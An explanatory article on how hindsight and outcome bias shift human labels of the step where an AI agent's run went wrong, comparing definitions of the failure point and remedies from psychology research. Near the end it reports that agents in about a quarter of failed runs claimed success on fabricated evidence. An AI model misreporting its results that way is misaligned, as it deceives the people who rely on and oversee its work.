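# Hindsight bias in human labels of where an AI agent went wrong

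## What it means to mark where an agent went wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps. At each step, it runs a command or clicks a button, reads the result, and decides what to do next. When an agent fails, a person often reads the record of the run and marks the step where it went wrong. Engineers use these marks to fix agents, and researchers use them to train models and to test automatic judges that try to find mistakes without human help. These uses all depend on the marked step being the mistake that caused the failure. But the reader can instead mark the step where the problem became visible, long after the damage was done, or an earlier step that looks wrong only to someone who knows how the run ended.

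### A website in the wrong folder

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks that automatic tests score at the end. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5, running in Terminus2, a program that connects a model to a terminal. It had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose history the program git keeps. At step 2 the agent searched for the repository and tried to move into it, in one command. The terminal printed nothing, as it would after a successful move, and the agent assumed the move had worked, though it was still in the folder where it had started. At step 6 it ran git commands to set up a branch and again saw no output. It then built the site's pages from step 7 to step 22 without an error. At step 23 it tried to stage the finished files, and git returned the message "not a git repository".

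Zhao and colleagues mark three points in this run. Step 2 is the *decisive error*, the mistake that annotators, who could see the whole run, judged to have settled the failure. Step 6 is the *lock-in*, the step after which the run never recovers. Step 23 is the *first visible sign*, the first step where the transcript openly shows a problem, in this case an error message.

Lock-in means that Zhao and colleagues saw no recovery afterwards, not that recovery was impossible. The agent could still have printed the name of its current folder at step 10. The three points do not always come in this order. An error message can appear while the agent still has time to recover, and some runs end without any visible sign. The decisive error may not be the first mistake, because agents repair some of their mistakes.

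### Transcripts and annotators

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who test agents, defines the *transcript* of a run as the complete record of that attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Many papers call this record a trajectory, a trace or a log. The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

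A transcript consists of numbered *steps*, and a step is usually one turn of the agent. In the coding transcripts in *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026), a step has four parts: the agent's written reasoning, a short statement of what it is doing, an action such as a file edit, and the observation, which is whatever the tool returned. The 102 transcripts total about 30 million characters, or roughly 300,000 each, the length of a short novel. Observations often make up more than 70% of the text, so the reader is looking for one bad decision, perhaps a sentence or two of reasoning, among file listings and program output. A wrong assumption is often harder to spot than an error message. In the git run, the only trace of it at step 2 was a missing line of output.

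A person who reads a transcript and marks the step where the agent went wrong is an *annotator*, and the mark is a label. Annotators are typically specialists. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues had three experts on AI agents label failed runs of systems in which several agents cooperate. For each run, the experts named one responsible agent, one step and a reason in plain words. They spent about 84 hours on 184 transcripts. The paper defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which is a stricter definition than Zhao and colleagues use. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), the annotators had at least a year's experience of building and debugging multi-agent systems. In *CodeTracer* (2026), the paper's authors did the labelling and could see the reference solution.

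Studies differ in whether annotators must always assign blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues required annotators to choose an agent even where none had made an obvious mistake, so every failed run in their collection has an agent marked as responsible. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, let annotators record that a run contained no mistake.

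Language models now do part of the labeling. For the collection that includes the git run, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed transcript and decided the final ones. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), an AI assistant proposes suspicious regions, and a single annotator per case confirms, corrects or rejects them. In *ReCast* (2026), three language models vote on the step where the agent went wrong, and people decide only the 384 of 1,496 failed runs that the vote doesn't settle. A "human label" can therefore mean anything from a person's own reading of the run to their approval of a model's proposal, and an annotator who starts from a proposal may well choose a label close to it.

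### What people do with the labels

The simplest use of these labels is debugging. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Trace grading* recommends labeling traces to find an agent's mistakes and improve the agent. The position of the label determines what the developer repairs. If the label is on step 23 of the git run, a developer might have the agent check for a repository before it stages files, but the next agent would still build the whole site in the wrong folder before finding out. A label on step 2 suggests a better repair, which is to have the agent confirm the current folder after every move.

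Researchers also use labels to restart failed runs. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard, and several of its comparisons restart the agent one step before the human-labeled step. If the label is step 23, the git agent restarts with a finished website in the wrong place. It could perhaps move the files, but a restart at step 2 would make that unnecessary. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a restart at the symptom comes too late.

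Rahman and colleagues also use their labels to train a verifier, a model that judges whether each of an agent's steps is correct. Such a verifier can supply the reward when developers train an agent, or pick the best of several attempts at the same task. The same labels provide the correct answers for grading automatic judges, which have to name the step that the annotators named. If the annotators had marked step 23, a judge that answered "step 2" would be graded as wrong, and a verifier trained on many such labels would learn to react to error messages. A model trained on labels that fall too early learns to treat sound steps as mistakes.

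### Late labels and early labels

Scoring a label requires a *reference step*, the step the scorer treats as the right answer. A *late label* falls after the reference step, and an *early label* falls before it. If step 2 is the reference step for the git run, labels on steps 6 and 23 are late, and a label on step 1 is early.

Several teams have written rules to keep annotators from marking an error too late. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues have annotators start from the final failure and trace back to the earliest step that introduces a new causal error, skipping steps that only inherit an earlier one. The annotators of *SearchAuditor* mark the earliest error that established the failure "rather than its downstream symptoms". Other rules keep annotators from marking an error too early. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, "not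 in hindsight". Wang and colleagues don't mark an error until the agent has settled on a flawed direction, so trying out a wrong hypothesis does not count.

These researchers evidently expect errors in both directions. Annotators may not follow the rules, and a rule against one error may encourage the other. Someone who works backwards through a failed run looking for a mistake has a good chance of finding one, whether or not it mattered.

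*AgentForesight* (2026) describes a mathematics run in which language models, not people, labelled the error too early. The decisive error came at step 6, but one model flagged step 4 and another flagged step 3, and the run could still have recovered from either step. The models stopped at the first thing that looked suspicious. Hindsight cannot explain their mistake, because they were auditing the run as it unfolded and had not seen the ending.

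### Hindsight bias, outcome bias and the last visible step

*Hindsight bias* means judging an event more foreseeable than it was because one knows that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described the effect in the 1970s in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* and found that people were largely unaware of it in themselves. Roese and Vohs (2012) give the example of a manager who hires someone the company dismisses a year later. Senior management reviews the decision and finds several "warning signs" that the manager should have noticed. The signs may have been real, but senior management looked for them already knowing the outcome, and probably nobody would have reviewed the decision if the employee had done well.

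People can search a long transcript in the same way, since it usually contains many loose ends that come to nothing. According to *Complexity in simulation-based education*, a paper on how instructors review training exercises, hindsight leads people to give more weight to factors that fit the known outcome and less to the rest. They then see early oddities as warnings and blame earlier steps. This would not make the label wrong in the git run. A reader who knows about step 23 may find the silence after step 2 glaring and exaggerate how easily the agent could have noticed it, but would still choose step 2, where Zhao and colleagues place the decisive error. Hindsight can make the label wrong in runs where the conspicuous early step was harmless or the agent had already corrected it.

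*Outcome bias* means judging a decision worse because it turned out badly, though the decider knew no more than the person judging. Baron and Hershey (1988) studied it with medical decisions and gambles in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. Gambles show clearly how it differs from hindsight bias. A reviewer who knows the exact odds of a bet has little room to exaggerate how foreseeable the loss was, but may still call the bet foolish because it lost. The reviewer then rates the decision lower without changing the estimate of the odds. Psychologists have disagreed about how closely the two biases are connected. An older view holds that outcome bias works partly through hindsight bias, while *Looking back on the London Olympics*, by Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, describes their effects as independent.

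Suppose the agent's search at step 2 had found the repository. The agent would have run the same command and skipped the same check, but the run might well have passed, and few readers would have called step 2 a mistake. A reader who calls the step careless only when the run fails is judging the outcome rather than the step. (Whether a reasonable step that happens to make the run fail should count as an error depends on the definition of error.) This outcome bias makes ordinary steps in a failed run look like errors. If the rule is to mark the earliest error, the bias tends to shift labels earlier, because an ordinary step mistaken for an error changes the label only if it comes before the decisive error.

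Blaming the last visible step is a different error from hindsight bias. The git run failed because the move into the repository failed, the agent skipped the check, and it carried on building after step 6. If any one of these had not happened, the website might have ended up in the right place. People often pick one such event as "the" cause, which is called *causal selection*. Step 23 isn't even one of these conditions, since staging the files only exposed a failure that was already there. Readers are drawn to it because it has the only conspicuous error message in the run. An annotator who didn't know whether the run passed would see the same message and might also mark step 23. The resulting label is late, whereas hindsight tends to produce early labels.

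### A question that data can answer

Shen and colleagues describe a label as "a judgment about a text, made in hindsight", by someone who cannot see what the agent would have done had it continued. They ask whether such labels land on causes or on symptoms. To turn this into a measurement, take the step number of the label and subtract the step number of the reference:

*signed displacement = label step − reference step*

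A positive displacement means the label is late, and a negative one means it is early. For the git run, a label on step 23 has a displacement of +21 and a label on step 1 has a displacement of −1. The sign has to stay in the record. If half the labels in a collection are ten steps late and half are ten steps early, the average displacement is zero even though every label is wrong. A plain accuracy score would show the errors but not their direction.

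Signed displacement shows whether labels are displaced from the decisive error and in which direction, but it cannot show whether knowledge of the outcome is the cause. In the mathematics run, the labels were early even though the judges had not seen the end. Testing the cause requires comparing annotators who know how a run ended with annotators who do not, on the same transcripts. Existing collections rarely allow this. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), for example, the labels describe completed runs that had failed, with the full history on view. The comparison also needs a reference step, because outcome knowledge might move labels towards the decisive error rather than away from it. In the git run, for instance, the message at step 23 sends a careful reader back to step 2.

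A second panel of experts makes a weak reference, since they would read the same text, also knowing the ending. Re-run tests and planted errors provide stronger references. In a *re-run test*, the researcher corrects one step, lets the agent continue from there, and sees whether the outcome changes. This tests the cause directly, but agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so a single continuation may succeed or fail by luck. A *planted error* is a mistake that the researcher inserts at a known step. Its position is certain, but it may be easier to spot than a mistake the agent made by itself.

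## Choosing which step counts as the failure point

Whether a label counts as late or early depends on how the scorer defines the failure point. Research teams define it differently, so they can mark steps that are far apart in the same run. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 44 failed runs from Who&When, the collection published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang and colleagues). The two teams marked the same step in only 16 runs.

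Some of the disagreements may be ordinary differences of judgment, but at least one comes from different definitions of the failure point. In that run, Who&When puts the failure at step 3, where a web-browsing agent could not open the documents it needed. The agent in charge later passed the job to a file-reading agent, which downloaded the paper and then, at step 33, tried to open a file that did not exist. Barke and colleagues mark step 33 because the run had recovered from the earlier trouble, so their label is thirty steps late under the Who&When definition.

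### A hotel booking that goes over budget

To compare the definitions, suppose a user asks a team of AI agents to book a hotel room in London for two nights, for at most 400 US dollars in total. A planner gives the instructions and a booking agent carries them out. A checker must compare the booking with the user's request before a payment agent pays. Rooms within this budget are available throughout the run.

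1. The planner restates the request correctly.
2. The planner searches for rooms on the wrong dates.
3. The planner notices the slip and repeats the search with the right dates.
4. The planner tells the booking agent to find a room for at most 400 pounds.
5. The booking agent lists rooms under 400 pounds.
6. The booking agent reserves a room for 390 pounds, which is well over 400 dollars.
7. The booking agent enters the guest's details.
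8. The checker approves the booking without noticing the currency.
9. The payment agent opens the payment page.
10. The payment agent pays, and the hotel gives no refunds.
11. The payment agent sends the receipt to the user's expense system.
12. The expense system returns an error message, because the amount is over the limit.

Step 12 is the first visible sign, and none of the definitions below selects it.

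### Five definitions

Zhang and colleagues define the failure point by asking what would have happened if the agent had acted correctly. Write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace it with a correct action, leave all earlier steps alone, and call the resulting run τ′. Then

*Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0*

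A mistake is decisive (Δ = 1) if correcting it turns failure into success. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest is the failure point. In the booking run, steps 4 and 8 both contain decisive mistakes, so the failure point is step 4. If the planner had written dollars at step 4, the booking agent would have looked for a cheaper room. A more careful checker at step 8 would also have saved the booking.

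The formula is ambiguous, though, about how later actions change. After the correction at step t, they are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this means that correcting the dates at step 2 also corrects everything that follows, including the currency. The run then succeeds, so step 2 counts as decisive even though the planner had already repaired the dates. Almost any early mistake would qualify on this reading. Zhang and colleagues are very unlikely to intend that, since they also write that not all mistakes lead to failure. The sensible reading is that later steps change only as a consequence of the correction. Correcting the dates at step 2 would not fix the pounds at step 4, so step 2 is not decisive.

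Another difference is that the paper's automatic judges are prompted to name the agent responsible for the failure and then the step where that agent "first made mistake". The planner is responsible for the booking failure, but its first mistake was the wrong dates at step 2. A judge that followed the wording exactly would answer step 2 and be marked wrong if the human label was on step 4.

*LongRCA Bench* defines the failure point as the earliest recorded step that introduces a decisive error relevant to the failure, provided that the error is still unrepaired when the run ends. Later steps that only carry out, pass on or expose the error do not count. This definition gives step 4 without requiring anyone to imagine a corrected run.

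Barke and colleagues also consider recovery. Their annotators first mark every failure in a run, including those the agents later put right. They then work backward from the end to the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. In the booking run this is step 4, because the agents never recovered from the wrong currency. But the paper also calls the failure point the "first unrecoverable failure", which could also mean the first failure from which recovery was impossible. On that reading the failure point is step 10, because the agents could have corrected the currency at any time before the payment.

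At least one label published by Barke and colleagues fits the looser meaning better. In a run of at least 120 steps, a browsing agent failed to find some arrival times at step 5. It kept searching without success, and the agent in charge then repeatedly tried to get the information by email. The label places the failure at step 5, although a later search might still have found the times.

The definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* does depend on whether recovery was possible. The failure point is the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

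*t\* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }*

This formula gives step 10, because the payment agent could still have compared the price with the original request and stopped after the checker's approval. However, the same paper has a written rule for checkers. If a later component has the explicit job of catching an error, the failure point is the step where it misses the error, which here is step 8. The two answers agree only if no agent after the checker could have stepped in.

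Inevitability is also hard to apply to runs where nothing irreversible happens. In the git run, the agent could have moved its finished website to the right folder even after the error message at step 23. A strict reading would put the failure point near the end of the run, when the agent lost its last chance to move the website. That would not much help a developer who wants to know how the website ended up in the wrong place.

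Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, a method for finding errors in the reasoning of language models, look for the earliest step from which the run could have succeeded. They keep the steps before j, replace step j, and let the model generate everything after it afresh:

*k = min { j : some replacement for step j leads to success }*

The formula is meant to find the first point where a correction could rescue the run, which suggests step 4. But it does not require step j to contain a mistake. Suppose the planner had added a reminder at step 1 that the limit was in dollars, not pounds. It might then have written the right currency at step 4, so the formula selects step 1, where the planner did nothing wrong.

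In practice, Zhu and colleagues compare the failed run with a successful attempt at the same task and try repairs only where the two differ. The search starts near the end and works backward until a repair succeeds, so it can stop at a later step than the formula gives. In the booking run, it might start with the approval at step 8. If changing that to a rejection makes the run succeed, the search stops before reaching step 4.

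| Source | Failure point | Step in the booking run |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Earliest mistake whose correction turns failure into success | 4 (2 if read literally) |
| Barke and colleagues | Earliest critical failure from which the agent does not recover | 4 (10 if recovery must be impossible) |
| *LongRCA Bench* | Earliest decisive error still unrepaired at the end | 4 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Earliest point at which failure is inevitable | 8 by the rule for checkers, 10 by the formula |
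| Zhu and colleagues | Earliest step whose replacement can lead to success | 4 as intended (1 if read literally) |

Suppose an annotator marks step 8. The label is four steps late under *LongRCA Bench*, correct under the rule for checkers, and two steps early under the inevitability formula. Anyone who suspects the annotator of bias should first check that the annotator and the scorer were using the same definition.

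### Repaired errors, faulty instructions and missed checks

A one-sentence definition leaves many cases open, so teams add written rules. The most important rule covers errors that the agent repairs, because these are common in failed runs. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators look for every local mistake in 50 failed runs, and they found 381, an average of 7.6 per run. The collection that the runs came from labels one error in each run as decisive. Of the other 331 mistakes, the agents later repaired 205, or 62%. Another 22 were never repaired but did no harm, such as a miscount of search results that no later step used.

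*LongRCA Bench* excludes any error that the agents correct before the run ends, and Qi and colleagues likewise tell annotators not to choose a mistake that the agent later corrects. This disposes of the wrong dates at step 2. In their count of mistakes, Qi and colleagues also say what a repair is. A later step has to return to the same matter and replace the wrong claim or action, and the annotator has to cite that step. (Even so, their annotators often disagreed about what had become of an error.)

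A later repair rules out an error as the failure point only if it fixes that same error. In one travel-planning run in *LongRCA Bench*, the agents treat the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. They later correct a mistake in the food and activity budget, but the lodging total stays wrong through several checks. An annotator who saw the budget correction and assumed that the costs were now right would wrongly rule out the lodging error.

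A repair can also come too late to help. The automatic method in *TRAJDEBUG* keeps a repaired error as a candidate for the failure point if the repair took more than half the run, since the agent may then have too little time left to finish the task. The wrong dates in the booking run wasted one step. If the planner had taken eight steps to notice them and then run out of time, step 2 would be a serious candidate.

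When an agent follows a faulty instruction, the annotator has to decide whether to mark the agent that gave it or the one that received it. *LongRCA Bench* marks the instruction if it already contained the decisive error and the recipient followed it without correcting the error. The failure point is therefore step 4, where the planner wrote pounds, rather than the reservation at step 6. If the planner had written dollars and the booking agent had misread them as pounds, the failure point would be the booking agent's step.

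An instruction may be faulty because of what it leaves out. In one coding run of 162 steps, the reference failure point is step 27, where an instruction calls for a new parser but doesn't mention connecting it to the function that needs it. An annotator who looks only for false statements could easily miss that step.

*LongRCA Bench* is stricter about blaming the task itself. An annotator may mark an input step as the failure point only if the task instruction openly contradicts the official test, and must cite both texts. Without this rule, annotators could easily avoid many difficult cases by saying the task was unclear.

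The written rules conflict on missed checks. *LongRCA Bench* labels the step that introduced the error, even if a checker later failed to catch it, though an annotator may mention the missed check in the explanation. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* labels the checker instead, on the reasoning that the system could still recover until the checker failed. In its example, an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should have caught it misses it.

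Both rules can be useful to a developer. A label on step 4 suggests that the planner should copy the currency from the request, while a label on step 8 suggests a better checker, which might catch other planning mistakes too. But the rule for checkers requires annotators to know what each agent's job was. If the checker in the booking run was told to check only the dates, it did not neglect its job by missing the currency, and the rule gives no reason to move the label to step 8.

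### Why the earliest step, and when it is the wrong one

Most of these definitions favour the earliest qualifying step. One reason is that a single bad decision can make many later steps look wrong. After step 4, the list of rooms, the reservation and the payment all conflict with the user's request, and an annotator who marked the most obvious conflict would probably choose the payment or the error message. Under the earliest-step rule, the annotator instead marks the step that introduced the wrong currency. The rule also determines which step to mark when correcting any one of several steps would have made the run succeed.

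Qi and colleagues tell their automatic judge not to prefer a later step "merely because the failure becomes more visible there". If an agent only repeats or worsens an earlier mistake, the judge should select the step where the mistake began. This instruction is sensible, but their experiments removed whole parts of the method at once, so they do not show whether the instruction itself moved any answers to earlier steps.

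Qi and colleagues choose the earliest error that explains the failure, which may not be the first error in the run. In one of their examples, a 49-step run, an airline customer wants to change a reservation for no more than $200. At step 13 the agent leaves a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25 it offers to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class, although the airline requires the same cabin for the whole reservation. A series of failed payments follows. Both the human label and the automatic method place the failure at step 25, because correcting the fee at step 13 would have left the impossible upgrade in place.

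The lodging error in *LongRCA Bench* shows a smaller difficulty. The agent recorded several rooms at steps 73 to 77 and misread the price each time. The reference label is step 73, but the room in the final plan first appears at step 74, so correcting only the entry at step 73 would not have fixed the plan. The label makes sense only if the annotator treats the five entries as one misunderstanding and marks where it began.

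A more serious objection is that the earliest step that changed the outcome may have been reasonable at the time. In a variant of the booking run, the user writes "at most 400" without giving a currency, and the planner assumes pounds because the hotel is in London. At step 5 the booking agent opens the user's profile, which shows that all limits are in US dollars. The agent ignores this and reserves the room for 390 pounds at step 6.

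Correcting step 4 would still have saved the run, so a purely counterfactual rule would select step 4 or an even earlier step. But at step 4 the planner had received no evidence against pounds. The booking agent had that evidence at step 6 and went ahead anyway. If the aim was to find the first mistake, a label on step 4 would be too early.

For this situation too, *TRAJDEBUG* instructs the judge to prefer the first step where the agent "had enough reasonable information to proceed correctly" and still went wrong. A separate prompt for tracking what happens to each error sets two conditions for treating the agent as truly committed to an error. The agent must act on the wrong belief or state it without hedging, and the evidence against that belief must already be visible in the transcript. If that evidence appears only later, the prompt assigns the error to the first step where the agent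 could see the evidence and still acted wrongly. In the changed booking run, that is step 6.

This correction can go too far. In the git run, the terminal printed nothing at step 2 to contradict the agent's assumption that it had moved into the repository. If a step counts as an error only when visible evidence contradicts the agent, step 2 no longer qualifies, and the label moves towards the error message at step 23. That is the late label the earliest rule was meant to prevent. Step 2 is a mistake only if the agent should have checked the folder before relying on it. That seems fair to expect, because the check takes one short command, but it is a judgment about how careful an agent should be, which a rule about visible evidence does not settle.

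Qi and colleagues instruct human annotators to look for an explicit mistake "supported by the available evidence", such as a contradiction of an earlier observation, but do not say whether the evidence must have been available to the agent at that step or only to the annotator. The annotators could see details that the agent lacked, including which tests the finished code had failed.

### What changed the outcome and what was a mistake

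Much of the difficulty comes from using one label to record both whether a different action at a step would have changed the outcome and whether the action taken was a mistake, given what the agent knew or could easily have found out at the time.

In the original booking run, the wrong dates at step 2 were a mistake but did not affect the outcome. Using pounds at step 4 was also a mistake, because the user had written dollars, and it did affect the outcome. If the user had written only "400", using pounds would still have changed the outcome, but it would be much less clear that it was a mistake, though the planner arguably should have asked which currency the user meant. Two careful annotators might agree on every fact about the run and still mark different steps, because one is judging whether a step was a mistake and the other whether it affected the outcome.

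Barke and colleagues sorted critical failures by type. They attributed 8 of 29 failed runs from a set of retail customer-service tasks to missing information in the user's request. In 9 of the 44 runs from Who&When, a safety policy or an access restriction had blocked the agents. These labels mark where a run got into trouble, but the agent did not necessarily make a bad decision there.

An annotator may not be able to tell from the transcript whether a browsing agent overlooked information or the website never contained it. When an agent returned without the information it needed, the annotators for Who&When had to visit the websites to find out.

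An annotator can record the two answers separately. The first is the earliest step where a different action would probably have saved the run. The second is the earliest step where the agent made a mistake, given what it knew, that contributed to the failure. Often they will be the same step. When they differ, someone who wants to restart the run needs the first, and someone who trains a model to recognise bad steps needs the second. A developer can use both. In the booking run without a stated currency, the planner should learn to ask which currency the user means, and the booking agent should learn to read the profile it has just opened.

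## What annotators should know about the outcome, and when

An annotator who records both answers needs different information for each. The annotator has to know that the run failed, and usually how, to name the step where a different action would have saved it. Judging whether the agent made a mistake given what it knew means disregarding the outcome, which psychologists have found people do badly. Anyone collecting labels therefore has to decide whether annotators see the outcome and, if so, when.

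### What the ending does to a reader's judgment

Fischhoff gave students in Israel descriptions of unfamiliar events, each about 150 words long. One passage described the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which had four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, but each group was given a different outcome, so three of them read a false one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage.

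Students who had read no ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory on average, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57.2%. Fischhoff used four events in six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, the reported outcome, whether or not it was true, seemed more likely to students who had read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The students also rated how much each detail in the passage had mattered, which is closer to what an annotator does. One detail was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale, one set of students rated its importance at an average of 4.28 when no ending was given, 5.78 after a British victory and 4.11 after a Gurkha victory. An annotator who knows how a 150-step run ended may likewise consider a step very important when another would pass over it.

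Asking annotators for written reasons does not solve the problem. In another of Fischhoff's experiments, students who had read an ending gave more reasons for their estimates than students who had not. An annotator may write a long, convincing explanation for labeling a step they would not have noticed without knowing the ending.

Fischhoff suggested several explanations for hindsight bias. People may combine the outcome with everything else they know about the event, so naturally that they don't notice. They may also reason backwards from the outcome, which hides other possible outcomes, much as tracing a maze from the exit hides the wrong turns. This second explanation raises a concern about labelling rules like those of Barke and colleagues, who have annotators work backwards from the end of a run. Working backwards helps annotators trace a symptom to an earlier cause, but it can also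 make the path from that cause to the failure look more certain than it was.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and an effect of d = 0.60, meaning the average judgments differed by 0.6 standard deviations. The failures date from 2024 and 2025, and the 2025 team concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that Chen and colleagues also used 608 participants to repeat a related experiment from 1977 and found a smaller effect, d = 0.40.

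Two failures do not overturn a large literature. In *Hindsight Bias* (2012), Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers that feature the bias, in fields from labour disputes to medical diagnosis. But the two failures are a good reason not to apply the figure of 10.8 points to transcripts. An annotator who comes to see the agent's failure as more likely may also keep the same label, since several steps can all look more ominous while the same one still looks worst.

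### The same decision with two endings

Fischhoff's students judged how likely an event had been. An annotator also judges whether a decision was good, and experiments on outcome bias are more relevant to that judgment. In the first of Baron and Hershey's five studies, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions. Some decisions came in two versions that differed only in whether the treatment succeeded, and the students rated the decision higher when it did. But each student saw both versions, and some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

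Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this problem by showing each of 692 online participants a single version. In the scenario, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes him pain and has forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either he or his physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds or fails. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

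When the physician made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). When the patient made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). Participants had to answer a question about the 8% risk correctly before they could continue, so they are unlikely to have learned anything about the odds from the failure.

Many participants would not have considered it a bias to judge a decision by its outcome. When asked whether they should take the outcome into account, they gave average answers above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people answered that they should not, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few people. Still, annotators without a written rule to ignore the outcome may well assume that a bad ending counts against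 a step, and some who accept the rule will break it without meaning to.

Every participant in the experiment learned an outcome, so the ratings do not show whether knowing about a failure lowered them or knowing about a success raised them. Annotators of failed runs see only bad outcomes, so the useful comparison for them would be between people who know the outcome was bad and people who don't know the outcome.

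Experts may not do better than online volunteers. In a 1991 study, Caplan, Posner and Cheney found that anaesthetists also judged identical care more harshly when the patient's injury was permanent rather than temporary. However, Aiyer and colleagues mention research suggesting that seniority weakens outcome bias. Experience in building agents might help annotators in the same way, but relying on it would be unwise.

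### Warnings and other remedies

Telling people to ignore the ending is the simplest remedy, but it barely reduced the bias in Fischhoff's second experiment. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points higher than students who had not been told it, compared with 10.8 points higher without the instruction. In his third experiment, students who knew the ending guessed how others who did not know it had answered, and the difference was 8.7 points. That task resembles asking an annotator what the agent could reasonably have noticed at the time.

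Explaining the bias did not remove it either. *I knew it all along*, a later work on hindsight, describes a 1977 experiment in which Fischhoff told participants about the bias and instructed them to avoid it, but it persisted. Research on auditors has had more encouraging results with simple instructions, so warnings may still help. A written rule against judging in hindsight, like that of Rahman and colleagues, is worth having anyway because it tells annotators what to judge, but the experiments suggest it won't be enough.

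Another common suggestion is to have people explain how the event could have turned out differently. This directly addresses one of Fischhoff's explanations for the bias, that people who know an outcome have trouble imagining any other. For a transcript, the annotator could describe how the agent might still have succeeded after the suspect step. If that is easy, the step may have been less damaging than it looked. The exercise takes little extra time, because an annotator looking for the decisive error has to think about alternative continuations anyway.

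An annotator could also write down what the agent was trying to do at a step, and on what evidence, before deciding whether the step was a mistake. Aiyer and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias. Agent transcripts often include the agent's written reasoning, which makes this exercise easier, though that reasoning may not fully explain why the agent acted.

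Hiding the ending is the only one of these remedies that does not depend on the annotator's self-control, but the ending is sometimes useful evidence.

### When the ending is evidence

Fischhoff accepted that people can legitimately learn from an outcome. He imagined a judge who knows of four wars just like the one in the passage, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the judge hears of another Gurkha victory, he can reasonably raise his estimate of the chance of a Gurkha win above 50%. Someone who runs an agent many times can learn from outcomes in a similar way. If the agent fails far more often in runs where it skips a certain check than in runs where it makes the check, skipping it is probably a bad habit, though a single failure is much weaker evidence of this.

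A single run's ending can still reveal facts that the transcript did not show at the time. In the git run, the error message at step 23 shows what the silence after step 2 meant. The annotator should use that information, but it does not show that the agent should have known at step 2 what the silence meant.

The ending can also help an annotator who lacks the expertise to judge a step directly, although a bare verdict of "failed" helps less than one might expect. Suppose the annotator cannot tell whether a line of code is wrong and puts the chance at 50%. Suppose too that runs fail 90% of the time when such a line is wrong and 60% of the time when it is right, because there are many other ways to fail. After a failure, the chance that the line is wrong is

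*0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6*

The verdict raises the estimate only from 50% to 60%. These numbers are invented, but a high failure rate is realistic. In the collection by Zhao and colleagues, 1,184 of 1,794 runs failed. A failed test that runs that particular line would be much stronger evidence. If annotators see the outcome at all, they should see the details as well as the verdict.

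Annotators also need the rest of the run to know whether the agent repaired an error. The definition in *LongRCA Bench* excludes repaired errors, so annotators could not apply it to only the first half of a transcript. *LongRCA Bench* adds that the failure point need not be recognisable when it occurs, so an annotator who uses this definition may be right to mark a step that looked harmless at the time.

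The ending is good evidence about what was true in the agent's environment and whether an error mattered, but poor evidence about whether the agent chose sensibly, provided the annotator can see and understand what the agent saw.

### Three ways to show a transcript

The usual method, which *LongRCA Bench* follows, is to show annotators everything, including the official result. This suits a definition of the error that depends on how the run ended, and it is the best method if the label is only used to choose where to restart. But it leaves annotators fully exposed to both biases.

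A collector can instead show the whole transcript but hide the result. This takes more than deleting the score. If annotators know that a collection contains only failed runs, they know how each run ended before they open it, so the collector has to mix in successful runs. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals were also about as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), so an annotator could not work out the result just by looking for an error message.

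Agents' own reports of the result are also unreliable. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence. Hiding the score protects annotators from hindsight bias, but it might also lead them to believe such a claim and decide that the run contained no serious error.

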